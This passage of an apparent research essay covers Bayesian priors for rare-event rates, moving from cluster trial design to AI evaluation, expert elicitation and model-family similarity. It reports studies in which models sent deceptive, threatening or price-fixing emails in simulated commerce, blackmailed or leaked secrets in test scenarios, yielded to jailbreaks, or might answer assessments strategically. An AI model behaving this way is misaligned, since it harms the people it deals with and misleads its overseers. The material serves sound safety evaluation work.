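Much of the difference between 0.0296 and the simpler summaries probably has causes other than the ratings. The New Zealand trial had only 41 patients, in four clusters, out of about 40,000 across the 16 trials, but its four large correlations make up a third of the sum used to calculate the simple mean. The hierarchical model gives such imprecise estimates little influence and treats the four as information about one trial. Averaging the estimates within each trial and then taking the median of the 16 averages gives 0.037 without using any ratings. Weighting the mean by outcome relevance raised it slightly.

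The model also estimated that, on the logit scale, the correlations had a standard deviation of about 1.16 between trials and 0.34 between outcomes in the same trial. Because the correlations varied much less within trials than between them, the 34 estimates were closer to 16 pieces of evidence than to 34.

Tishkovskaya and colleagues used the prior's median to set the sample size. The trial needed 480 patients with 40 units or 450 with 50, compared with 600 and 500 using the simple median of 0.05. They present the smaller trial as an advantage of the method. But under the prior, a design based on the median has a 50% chance of having less than 80% power, and the prior's upper tail is long.

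### Using the whole distribution

Williamson, Tishkovskaya and Wilson (2025), in *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance*, redesigned the same trial with the same prior. They replaced power at a single value of ρ with assurance, which is the power averaged over the whole prior. For a true difference δ and N patients in total, the power of a two-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

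power = Φ(δ√(N/(4σ²D)) − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Normal variable falls below x, σ is the standard deviation of the symptom score, and D is the design effect. To allow for units of different sizes, they used

D = 1 + ((1 + ν²)m − 1)ρ

where m is now the average number of patients per unit and ν is the standard deviation of the unit sizes divided by their mean. With equal sizes, ν is 0 and D is the ordinary design effect. They drew 10,000 values of ρ from the prior, calculated the power for each, and took the average. They then looked for the smallest trial with an average of 80%.

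Assurance requires a larger trial because power can fall further than it can rise. With 480 patients in 40 units, the formula gives a power of about 91% at the bottom of the prior's 95% interval for ρ and only 29% at the top. Average power is about 74%, by a rough calculation from the prior's published percentiles, so the first design had a lower chance of success than its planners intended.

| Method | Patients with 50 units | With 40 units | With 30 units |
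|---|---|---|---|
| Power at the simple median, 0.05 | 600 | 720 | 1,110 |
| Power at the prior's median, 0.0296 | 450 | 480 | 570 |
| Assurance, with ρ uncertain | 550 | 680 | 900 |
| Assurance, with ρ, σ and ν uncertain | 600 | 720 | 1,050 |
| Power at the upper quartiles of ρ, σ and ν | 1,150 | 2,280 | Over 3,000 |

The figures in the first row are higher than the 500 to 600 in the 2023 article because they allow for units of different sizes. For the fourth row, Williamson and colleagues also gave σ and ν priors, centred on the feasibility trial's estimates of 8.32 and 0.49. They allowed σ and ρ to be correlated because both depend on how much the units differ. The uncertainty about σ and ν increased the sample size by 6% to 9% with 40 or 50 units and by 17% with 30, in each case less than the uncertainty about ρ had.

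With 40 or 50 units, the full assurance calculation requires exactly as many patients as the simple median of 0.05. The saving reported in 2023 therefore came from ignoring most of the prior. The prior is still useful because it gives the planners a reason to believe that 720 patients are enough. The simple median happened to give the same answer, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Williamson and colleagues kept δ fixed at 2.52 points, the smallest difference that would matter to patients. If δ has a prior too, the assurance can never exceed the prior probability that the treatment works, so it may not reach 80% at any sample size. An optimistic prior for δ can also reduce the required sample size. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2022) also used a prior built from 34 estimates in 16 trials. It found that adding a prior for δ typically led to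 much smaller required samples than an ordinary power calculation.

### What the sensitivity checks tested

Both articles report how the results changed with different importance weights and different sets of studies. Tishkovskaya and colleagues found that the prior was not very sensitive to the importance weights. Williamson and colleagues recalculated the sample sizes with five alternative priors. One gave the raters equal importance weights (0.125 each), and another used "differentiated" weights based on a ranking of the raters by Cronbach's alpha. The other three used only the 4, 8 or 12 most relevant trials.

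| Prior for ρ | Assurance, 50 units | Assurance, 40 units | Power at the median, 50 units | Power at the median, 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 720 | 450 | 480 |
| Equal importance weights | 650 | 760 | 450 | 520 |
| Differentiated importance weights | 650 | 800 | 500 | 520 |
| Top 4 trials | 600 | 720 | 400 | 440 |
| Top 8 trials | 700 | 920 | 450 | 480 |
| Top 12 trials | 750 | 960 | 450 | 480 |

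Dropping the four least relevant trials raised the assurance-based total by 25%, to 750, with 50 units and by 33%, to 960, with 40 units. The prior's median hardly moved, but its upper tail changed, and the upper tail determines how likely the trial is to be too small. A planner who looked only at the median would have concluded that the choice of trials made no difference.

The trials the panel considered least relevant have a surprisingly large effect on the prior. Some of this effect is legitimate, because 16 trials give a better estimate of the centre and spread of the correlations than 12 do. But part of it is probably due to the scale problem from the previous section. A trial with a very low weight adds little to the weighted scatter unless its result is extreme, but it still raises the divisor in the estimate of the between-study variance. Including many barely relevant trials can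 therefore lower the estimated variance and make the prior narrower.

This weakens the 2023 article's advice to be highly inclusive when choosing studies. Tishkovskaya and colleagues gave this advice because the model fitted worse when they included only the most relevant trials. But measures of fit are usually comparable only between models of the same data, and here the data changed each time. Even a fair comparison would show how well the model describes the past trials, not how well it predicts the new one.

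Neither article reports results with the same relevance weight for every study. The "equal weights" in Williamson and colleagues' analysis apply to the importance of the raters, whose ratings still distinguish between the studies. A run with all the relevance weights set to 1 would take an analyst only a few minutes and would show how much the expert panel contributed. Without it, we can't tell whether the eight experts' ratings improved on a hierarchical model that treats all 16 trials alike.

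The paper also did not test how the prior changes when all the relevance weights are multiplied by the same number. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that if every rater had halved every rating, the 95% interval would have narrowed from 0.0013–0.330 to about 0.003–0.20. The prior's width therefore depends partly on how generous the raters were, which the agreement checks could not assess.

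Analysts also could not check the prior against a true value, because the trial was still being planned. A single result would not have been a strong test, since the 95% interval covers a 250-fold range. Analysts could instead hide each past trial in turn and predict its correlation from the others. But the panel rated how relevant each trial was to the new one, not to the hidden one, so a proper test would need new ratings for every prediction. The example shows that a small team can carry out every step and reach a usable decision, but not that the ratings made the prior more accurate.

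### The same correlation in AI evaluations

AI evaluators face the same clustering when they run a model several times on each task. The tasks correspond to the stroke units and the runs to the patients. A model that deletes its records in one run of a task is more likely to do so in another run of the same task, so the runs are not independent.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 50 times on each of 20 tasks and finds a misbehaviour rate of 10%. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 12%. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the runs provide only as much information as about 64 independent runs, and the interval widens to roughly 3% to 17%. More runs on the same tasks would barely help, because each task can provide no more information than 1/ρ independent runs, or about 3.3 here. Spreading the 1,000 runs over 500 tasks would make them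 equivalent to about 770 independent runs. The correction is necessary when the tasks represent a wider range of situations. If the evaluator cares only about those 20 tasks, repeated runs on them do make the estimate precise.

Clustering also affects the 50 clean runs from the first section, which gave a 95% upper bound of 5.7% with a flat prior. If they were 10 runs on each of five tasks, and ρ is 0.3, they carry as much information as about 13.5 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 19%.

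Different prompts can be correlated too, if they are variations on the same idea. Llewellyn and colleagues found signs of clustering in every benchmark they examined. They also tested two small language models on four sets of attacks, with 25 runs per prompt. They analyzed the results with a statistical model that groups similar prompts and assumes every prompt in a group has the same success rate. The usual methods overestimated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, an ordinary standard error would be too small by a factor of about 2.4.

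Their corrected intervals are nevertheless often narrower than the ordinary ones. For one set of attacks on Mamba-2.8B, the ordinary interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, while the corrected one was 24% to 28%. Their method averages the success rates of the groups in the benchmark, so its interval leaves out uncertainty about how other kinds of attack would fare. An evaluator who wants to predict a model's behaviour outside the benchmark has to add the variation between groups.

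Ignoring clustering in the direct test of the target system makes the final estimate look too certain. In the past studies, it understates the sampling errors, so the hierarchical model attributes too much of the scatter to differences between systems and the prior tends to become too wide. Analysts should therefore multiply each past study's sampling variance by its design effect before fitting the model.

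To do this, they need a value for ρ, and a pilot test with a dozen tasks will estimate it about as poorly as the feasibility trial did with 12 stroke services. Evaluators could follow the stroke team's approach and build a prior for ρ from earlier evaluations. Any evaluation that ran several tasks more than once can supply an estimate if the results of each run were published, not just the overall score.

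## How well experts judge AI safety parameters

A panel rating the relevance of AI studies would come from the same small pool of specialists who have already estimated AI risks directly. Those estimates show how much such experts agree and, in one case, how close the estimates came to a measured result.

### Turning test results into probabilities

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot study on how much a language model would help criminals. Cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that a group attacking a large company would succeed in creating the malware for the attack if it had the model's help. Professional forecasters had put this probability at 25% for a group without AI. To specify how capable the model was, the researchers picked five challenges from Cybench, a set of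 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had solved these five in times ranging from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, the researchers told the experts to assume it was the hardest challenge the model could solve.

Of 20 invited experts, seven finished, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misread the question. The experts worked online in two groups. For each challenge they had 7.5 minutes to answer alone, 5 to discuss and 2.5 to revise. Their revised answers were:

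| Fastest human time on the hardest challenge solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% to 29% | 25.5% to 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% to 75% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them greatly. Group B thought the challenges were isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a challenge was to how well it represented a real network.

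The two groups had the same test results but disagreed about what those results implied for real attacks. This is a disagreement about relevance, so they would probably have given different relevance ratings too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, rather than from a lack of measurements.

Discussion probably explains only part of the gap. When the groups had discussed only the easiest challenge, their first answers on the 42-minute challenge already differed, ranging from 35% to 55% in Group A and from 25% to 30% in Group B. Discussion then halved the range within Group A. By the last challenge, the five remaining experts held closer to two opinions than five. Their average was 58%, about 12 points from the nearest individual answer.

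### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the method to nine kinds of attack. Human experts covered only one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert considered ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, then led a workshop on the experts' reasons, and the experts answered again. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), adds that the procedure includes advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises.

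The experts disagreed far more about open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. The variance in their estimates of quantities also grew with the AI's assumed capability, while the variance for probabilities stayed about the same. The researchers point out that this could simply be because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Two estimates of a rare misbehaviour rate, 0.1% and 3%, are less than three percentage points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of about 31. A hierarchical prior works on the logit scale, where that is a large disagreement. So the low variance for probabilities in the ransomware study may not carry over to misbehaviour rates, which are more like the open-ended quantities than like a 25% chance of success.

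The researchers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group average gave wider ranges. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts' ranges had almost nothing to do with how unusual their answers were. This doesn't prove overconfidence, since the average may itself be wrong, but it is a reason not to take stated ranges at face value. Some experts also made simpler mistakes. One gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability.

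### Forecasts of a trial that then reported

Nobody knows the true values in either cyber study, so the best check on accuracy comes from a biology study of novice gain. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many in each group would complete all three core tasks.

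| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.2 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

We calculated the last column from the group medians, so it only approximates what a typical individual believed. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, gave estimates furthest from both success rates. But their main error was in judging how well novices would do in general. They were closer than the superforecasters on the odds ratio, which an analyst would use to measure novice gain for a hierarchical model.

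The trial was also too small to determine the size of the gain. The reported rates correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, which gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.2 to 3. The forecast of 27% success with language models was clearly too high, but a ratio of 2.7 is still just possible.

Experts have made the opposite error about test scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Together, these results suggest that experts underestimated how well models could do on a test and overestimated how much that would help a novice in a laboratory. The samples overlap too little to be sure that the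 same people made both mistakes. Still, the second mistake concerns how test results carry over to the real setting, which experts also have to judge when they rate a study's relevance.

### Simulated experts

Each human panel takes weeks or months, so the ransomware researchers used simulated experts for the other eight attack models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, each describing a specialist with a particular background, and collected an estimate from each.

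The simulated experts could be compared with human experts on the ransomware model. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply through the model, so the increase in total risk implied by the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase implied by the simulated ones. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more closely than the humans did. They sometimes gave a more capable AI a lower estimate than a less capable one, although they were told in the prompt that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could.

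Narrow ranges can also distort the central results. In two of the nine attack models, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI reduces total risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the experts' belief that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to their replacing wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones. Narrowing a skewed range can lower its mean even if the median stays the same. For example, if damage follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the log scale), reducing the standard deviation on that scale from 1.5 to 0.5 lowers the mean by 63%, because most of the expected damage was in the upper tail.

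In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels against known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published scores for 10 to 23 AI agents each, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel of five personas to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the other agents' average score.

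The highest correlations should be interpreted with care. The BountyBench benchmark has three types of task that differ greatly in difficulty, so predicting the average for each type already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a type, the panels' correlation was 0.71. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

When Lorenz and Fritz then hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations within task types fell to 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40. Negative correlations can arise because a panel that knows nothing will guess near the average of the visible scores, and hiding a high score lowers that average. Most of the improvement came from revealing which agents the scores belonged to, while descriptions of the benchmarks alone barely helped. This is encouraging for a relevance panel because it suggests that the simulated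 experts can use knowledge of how one AI system compares with another.

The panels also repeated the two cyber studies. GPT-5.1's answers to the malware questions differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. For the number of attackers and attempts per attacker in the ransomware study, Opus 4.1 predicted a larger effect at high capability than people did, while GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to the human ones. Sonnet 4.5's low estimates may therefore be specific to that model rather than typical of simulated experts.

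### Five personas on one model

Five personas give much less information than five people with separate careers. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, first-round answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona.

If these differences reflect errors, the variance between models is about four times the variance between personas, so the errors of two personas on the same model correlate at roughly 0.8. Five personas are therefore worth about 1.2 independent experts, by the formula used earlier for human panels. Adding personas could not raise this above 1.25, but running the same five on a second model would raise it to about 2.3. These figures are too high because they leave out any mistake that both models make.

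One such mistake occurred in the ransomware study. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The question was about the payment when a victim does pay, but on each model four of the five personas started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000, so eight of the ten apparent experts shared the same misreading. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the personas' written reasoning, and most of the gap from the human estimates disappeared when they clarified the question.

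Letting the personas see each other's answers makes the panel look more certain without adding information. After this feedback, the difference between personas fell from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the difference between models fell only from 4.8 to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and by disagreement between models.

Using a model to rate studies of its own family also creates a conflict of interest. In the earlier example, three past systems misbehaved in 2%, 10% and 30% of runs. Suppose the system with the 30% rate is the rating model's predecessor. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 1, the centre of the prior is 8.8%. If the model rates its predecessor's study at 0.25, the centre falls to 4.9%. The lower figure benefits the developer that trained the rating model, and training could produce such a bias without anyone intending it.

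In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also caution that the estimating tool has the same kind of architecture as the system it assesses, and that more capable models may recognise the assessment and give biased or strategic answers. They report the view that an organisation should not both serve a developer and audit its models. By the same reasoning, organisers should keep models from the target's own family off the panel, and can compare each family's ratings of its own studies with other families' ratings of the same studies. Hiding results in the dossier offers less protection with models than with people, because a model may have learned the published results in training.

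### Whether to ask for numbers at all

Jackson and colleagues describe experiments, historical records and expert judgement as three sources of evidence for AI risk models. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to use it. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records rarely show what part AI played. Experts struggle to give informed answers without data from the other two sources. They consider it desirable to combine all three, but find that how to select and aggregate them in a principled way remains an open problem. Relevance ratings might solve part of this problem by using expert judgement to decide how much each experiment or record should count.

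Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that asking experts for a single probability hides what they don't know. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the probability of a star based on those sides is 1/3. But you know of a star on only one of the six sides, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two is ignorance, which Lohn thinks dominates questions about AI catastrophe.

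He proposes recording three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The probability is C/(C + N). An expert with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995 assigns a probability of 0.1%, while one with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.0015 assigns 25%. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250, although they see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

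The method has its own problems, and Lohn concedes several of them. People have less practice giving these numbers than giving probabilities. Different rules for combining experts' numbers can also produce quite different answers. If one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to safety, one rule gives a Plausibility of 4% and another gives 32%. Lohn still wants policymakers to ask for a probability, along with questions about the strength of the evidence on each side.

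The main reply is that people who make a decision rely on some number anyway, even if they never write it down. If releasing a model is worthwhile only when the chance of serious failure is below 1%, a developer that releases it is acting as if the chance is below 1%. Given a Belief of 0% and a Plausibility of 60%, somebody would still have to choose a number between them before deciding. The ransomware researchers add that published numbers let critics find exactly where they disagree.

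A prior over a rate also avoids much of Lohn's objection, because it separates randomness from ignorance. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) both give a 50% chance of failure on the next run, but the first allows almost any underlying rate, while the second puts most of its weight on rates near 50%. Lohn replies that analysts can rarely justify the shape such distributions impose, which is a fair reason to try several shapes.

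His distinction is particularly useful for relevance ratings, because an expert who rates a study at 0.5 may know that it is moderately relevant or may have no idea how relevant it is. Organisers could also ask for the lowest and highest plausible ratings, then check how much the prior changes across that range.

### Testing relevance ratings on past releases

All these studies asked experts for values or forecasts, as did *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Delphi study with 272 experts. None asked experts how relevant each past study was and turned the answers into weights, so it is unclear whether experts are better at judging relevance or at giving values and forecasts. Whether to break a risk into steps is also disputed. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about the cyber models, guessed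 that asking experts directly for the annual risk would work better.

For catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues note, there are no outcomes to test against. Misbehaviour rates and monitor miss rates are easier, because evaluators measure them after many releases. A test could work as follows:

1. Choose a few dozen past releases from several developers, each with a published result for a specific behaviour.
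2. For each release, prepare a dossier of the studies that were public beforehand, and hide the release's own result.
3. Have every expert estimate the rate directly for a random half of the releases and rate the relevance of the past studies for the other half. This separates the effect of the method from the skill of the expert.
4. Turn both kinds of answer into priors by rules fixed in advance, including how to set the between-study variance.
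5. Score each prior by the probability it gave to the result that evaluators actually observed.

The scoring rule rewards a narrow prior only when it is right. Suppose evaluators ran a new model 200 times:

| Prior | Probability of exactly 2 failures | Probability of exactly 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Beta(1, 9), mean 10% | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Beta(1, 99), mean 1% | 15% | 0.008% |

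The third prior scores 30 times as well as the flat one if the model failed twice, but about 60 times worse if it failed 20 times. Each method's total score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all the releases.

Two controls would show whether the ratings help. The first is a hierarchical prior that gives every study a weight of 1, a comparison the stroke trial lacked. The second shuffles the experts' ratings among the studies for each release. Shuffling preserves the average and spread of the ratings, so the scale problem affects the original and shuffled ratings equally. Only the match between ratings and studies changes.

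Simulated experts could run a low-cost first version of the test, since they can produce new ratings for every hidden result. Lorenz and Fritz's benchmarks already supply suitable data. The panel would rate how relevant each of the other agents is to the hidden agent, instead of estimating the hidden agent's score. These benchmarks measure capability, so success on them would not guarantee success with misbehaviour. The hidden results should also postdate the rating model's training data. If shuffled ratings score as well as the real ones, organisers can skip the panel and weight every study equally.

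## Whether AI systems are exchangeable

Relevance ratings can improve a prior only if AI systems resemble one another in ways that experts can recognise. The argument for learning about a new system from old ones has three premises:

1. The new system's true rate comes from the same distribution as the old systems' rates, once the relevance weights have allowed for mismatches.
2. Experts can tell which old systems are closest to the new one.
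3. Systems that look close also misbehave at similar rates.

A model's developer, family, release date and benchmark scores are usually public, but developers publish much less about how they trained it. Experts therefore have to judge how similar models are mainly from those public traits, so the method depends on how well the traits predict misbehaviour.

### What exchangeability means

Suppose five unlabelled, sealed envelopes each contain the misbehaviour rate of a different model. The rates are exchangeable for you if shuffling the envelopes would not change any probability you assign, such as the probability that the first contains a rate above 10%, or that the first two both do. The rates need not be equal or independent. Finding rates near 20% in the first three envelopes would raise the rate you expect in the fourth. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation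 of random-effects meta-analysis*, describe exchangeability as expecting the values to be "similar, yet non-identical".

If someone now writes "no safety training" on two of the envelopes, the five rates are no longer exchangeable, because you would expect higher rates in those two. The rates in the two marked envelopes may still be exchangeable with each other, and so may the rates in the three unmarked ones. Rates are conditionally exchangeable if they are exchangeable among systems that share a known trait.

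Relevance weights rely on a version of this idea. A weight of 0.25 lets a system's logit lie twice as far from the centre, but the model otherwise treats the systems as exchangeable. A weight cannot represent a belief that a system's rate is higher or lower than the others', a problem discussed in the next section.

Formally, exchangeability means that the joint distribution of the true rates stays the same however the analyst reorders the systems. Higgins and colleagues explain that, under broad conditions, the analyst can then treat the rates as independent draws from a common, unknown distribution, as the hierarchical model does. The population behind this distribution is imaginary. Medical studies are not a random sample from it, because researchers design each one in light of earlier results. AI developers likewise train each model to do better where the last one failed.

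Exchangeability is therefore a judgement about what the analyst knows, and no test can confirm it. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* makes the same point about medical trials, and notes that factors which change a treatment's effect can undermine the assumption. Data can still show that an analyst has ignored a relevant trait.

### Two studies that disagree about families

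*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models that ran competing vending-machine businesses in year-long simulations. An automated grader classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between the models as containing a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate retail prices. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, a 17-fold difference in odds.

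| Family | Versions | Average rate | Standard deviation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.2% | 12.7 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.2% | 12.8 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.9% | 4.6 points |

The standard deviation of misalignment rates between versions of the same model family averaged 10.0 points, compared with 2.2 points between the three family averages. Li and colleagues conclude that family is not the main source of variation in misalignment rates.

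That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because an average of several versions varies less than a single version does. Even if family made no difference, the observed variation between versions would make the family averages differ by about 5.5 points. They differ by only 2.2, which gives no sign of a family effect, but three families are too few to rule one out. Family averages this close together would occur about 15% of the time if families did not differ, and about 8% of the time if they truly differed by 5 points.

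Sampling noise also accounts for some of the variation between versions. The 95% interval for the overall rate, 8.9% to 16.6%, is three times as wide as it would be if the emails were independent. For a model with about 200 emails, the average, the standard error would be 2.4 points if the emails were independent and is about 7 with this much clustering. The higher figure is probably too high, since some of the clustering comes from differences between the models themselves, but it would account for about half of the variance between versions. Some models sent far fewer emails, as few as 21. The highest rate, 38.1%, matches 8 misaligned emails out of 21, so it may come from a model with that few emails. If it does, that model's true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 62%. Graders from two other developers ranked the models similarly, but they graded the same emails, so their agreement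 does not reduce this noise.

The rates also depend partly on the other models in the simulation. A model had 1.65 times the odds of sending a competitor a misaligned email if that competitor had recently sent it one. An expert rating such a study needs to consider both which model the target system uses and who it will deal with.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) found much stronger resemblance within model families in responses to harmful requests. The study gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families, and human annotators rated the harm in the responses.

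| Family | Attacks that succeeded, older model | Newer model | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9% | 19% | × 2.4 |
| GPT | 19% | 27% | × 1.6 |
| Qwen | 39% | 34% | ÷ 1.2 |
| Pixtral | 62% | 55% | ÷ 1.3 |

The families ranked in the same order in both generations. The standard deviation between family averages was about 19 points, compared with about 5 between versions of one family, so averaging the versions cannot explain the result here. The sizes of the changes are less certain because the paper's text gives lower rates for the older Claude and GPT models than its table does, and because the two generations had different annotators.

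The two studies may disagree because developers control some behaviours more directly than others. A developer decides how readily its models refuse harmful requests and can keep that policy in the next version. The developer is less likely to have a policy about honesty in emails between vending-machine businesses. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low rates mainly to frequent refusals, and the newer Claude model refused less often than the older one.

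An audit of safety benchmarks, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), gives this explanation some support. Wang, Han and colleagues tested how well about 40 models from 12 developers resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and how often the models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. After adjusting for capability, they found that differences between developers had an effect size of 0.57 for jailbreaks and 0.34 for blackmail and leaking, where 0 means no difference. The gap remained when they left out any one developer. But these figures come from only seven developers, some with just three or four models.

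### What changes between generations

Researchers cannot tell from a developer's previous model whether the next one will be safer. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to develop attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was also the most vulnerable when tested on 400 standard harmful requests without the search.

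Mitra ran the search only three times per model and does not claim statistical significance. The grader was also unreliable. When a larger model checked some of its harmful labels, it confirmed 74% of them, and the two graders' labels agreed only weakly overall. The generations differed in size, and Gemma 3 was the first that could process images, so we can't tell which change made it more vulnerable.

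These figures allow a small test of borrowing within a family. If an analyst had given the first three generations full relevance, the hierarchical model would have produced a prior for Gemma 4 centred on 24%, with a 95% plug-in interval of 11% to 45%. The measured rate of 12.3% is just inside that interval.

For cybercrime requests alone, the same method fails badly. Attacks had succeeded 70%, 47% and 83% of the time against the first three generations, which gives a prior centred on 69% with an interval of 24% to 94%. The rate for Gemma 4 was 1.9%. Three results give a poor estimate of the spread, but widening the interval to allow for this would lower its bottom end only to about 3%. Cybercrime is the most extreme of the seven categories, so it does not show how often the method fails. The developer probably fixed this specific weakness, perhaps because the earlier rates were so high,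 and a model that treats all four rates as draws from one distribution cannot represent that kind of response.

Models of the same generation can be much more alike. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 narrow datasets, such as incorrect financial advice, and measured how far misbehaviour spread to unrelated topics. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result, two sizes of Gemma 3 scored 0.217 and 0.220, and two sizes of Qwen3 scored 0.236 and 0.197. Later generations scored much lower, at 0.079 for Gemma 4 and 0.001 for Qwen3.8. The Qwen3.8 score may be low partly because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

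Models with similar overall scores can also behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on a standard set of eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight specific behaviours, most often deception. So an expert who knows that two models have the same general misalignment rate still knows little about how often each one deceives people.

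### Similar capability is a poor guide

Wang and colleagues measured models' capability by their scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the first 21 models they tested, the more capable ones tended to behave worse in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, with a correlation of −0.45 between capability and good behaviour. In 19 models they added later, the correlation was +0.07.

This does not prove that the relationship changed. The 95% interval for the difference in correlation between the original and expanded sets includes zero, as does the interval for the original correlation. The relationship may never have existed outside the first 21 models. In the commerce study, too, capability rank had almost no correlation with misalignment (−0.07 across 12 models).

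Small sets of models easily produce correlations like this by chance. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks in seven models, but it was +0.02 in 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Models with similar capability can also behave very differently. The models o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly the same capability score but avoided blackmail and leaking in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. An expert can't solve this problem by comparing only models from the same developer. More capable models behaved better at Anthropic and OpenAI but worse at Mistral and Qwen, though there were only four to eight models from each developer.

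Results on a closely related test seem more useful. After adjusting for capability, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether models carry out harmful tasks, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. AgentHarm scores correlated at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaking.

The evidence so far supports some inferences better than others:

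| What two systems share | What an expert may infer | What an expert may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Some similarity in how readily they refuse harmful requests | Similar honesty or conduct on long tasks |
| Family and generation | Probably a similar overall response to fine-tuning, even at different sizes | The same mix of misbehaviours |
| Family, one generation apart | A roughly similar overall rate of compliance with harmful requests | That the newer model is safer, or that it has the same specific weaknesses |
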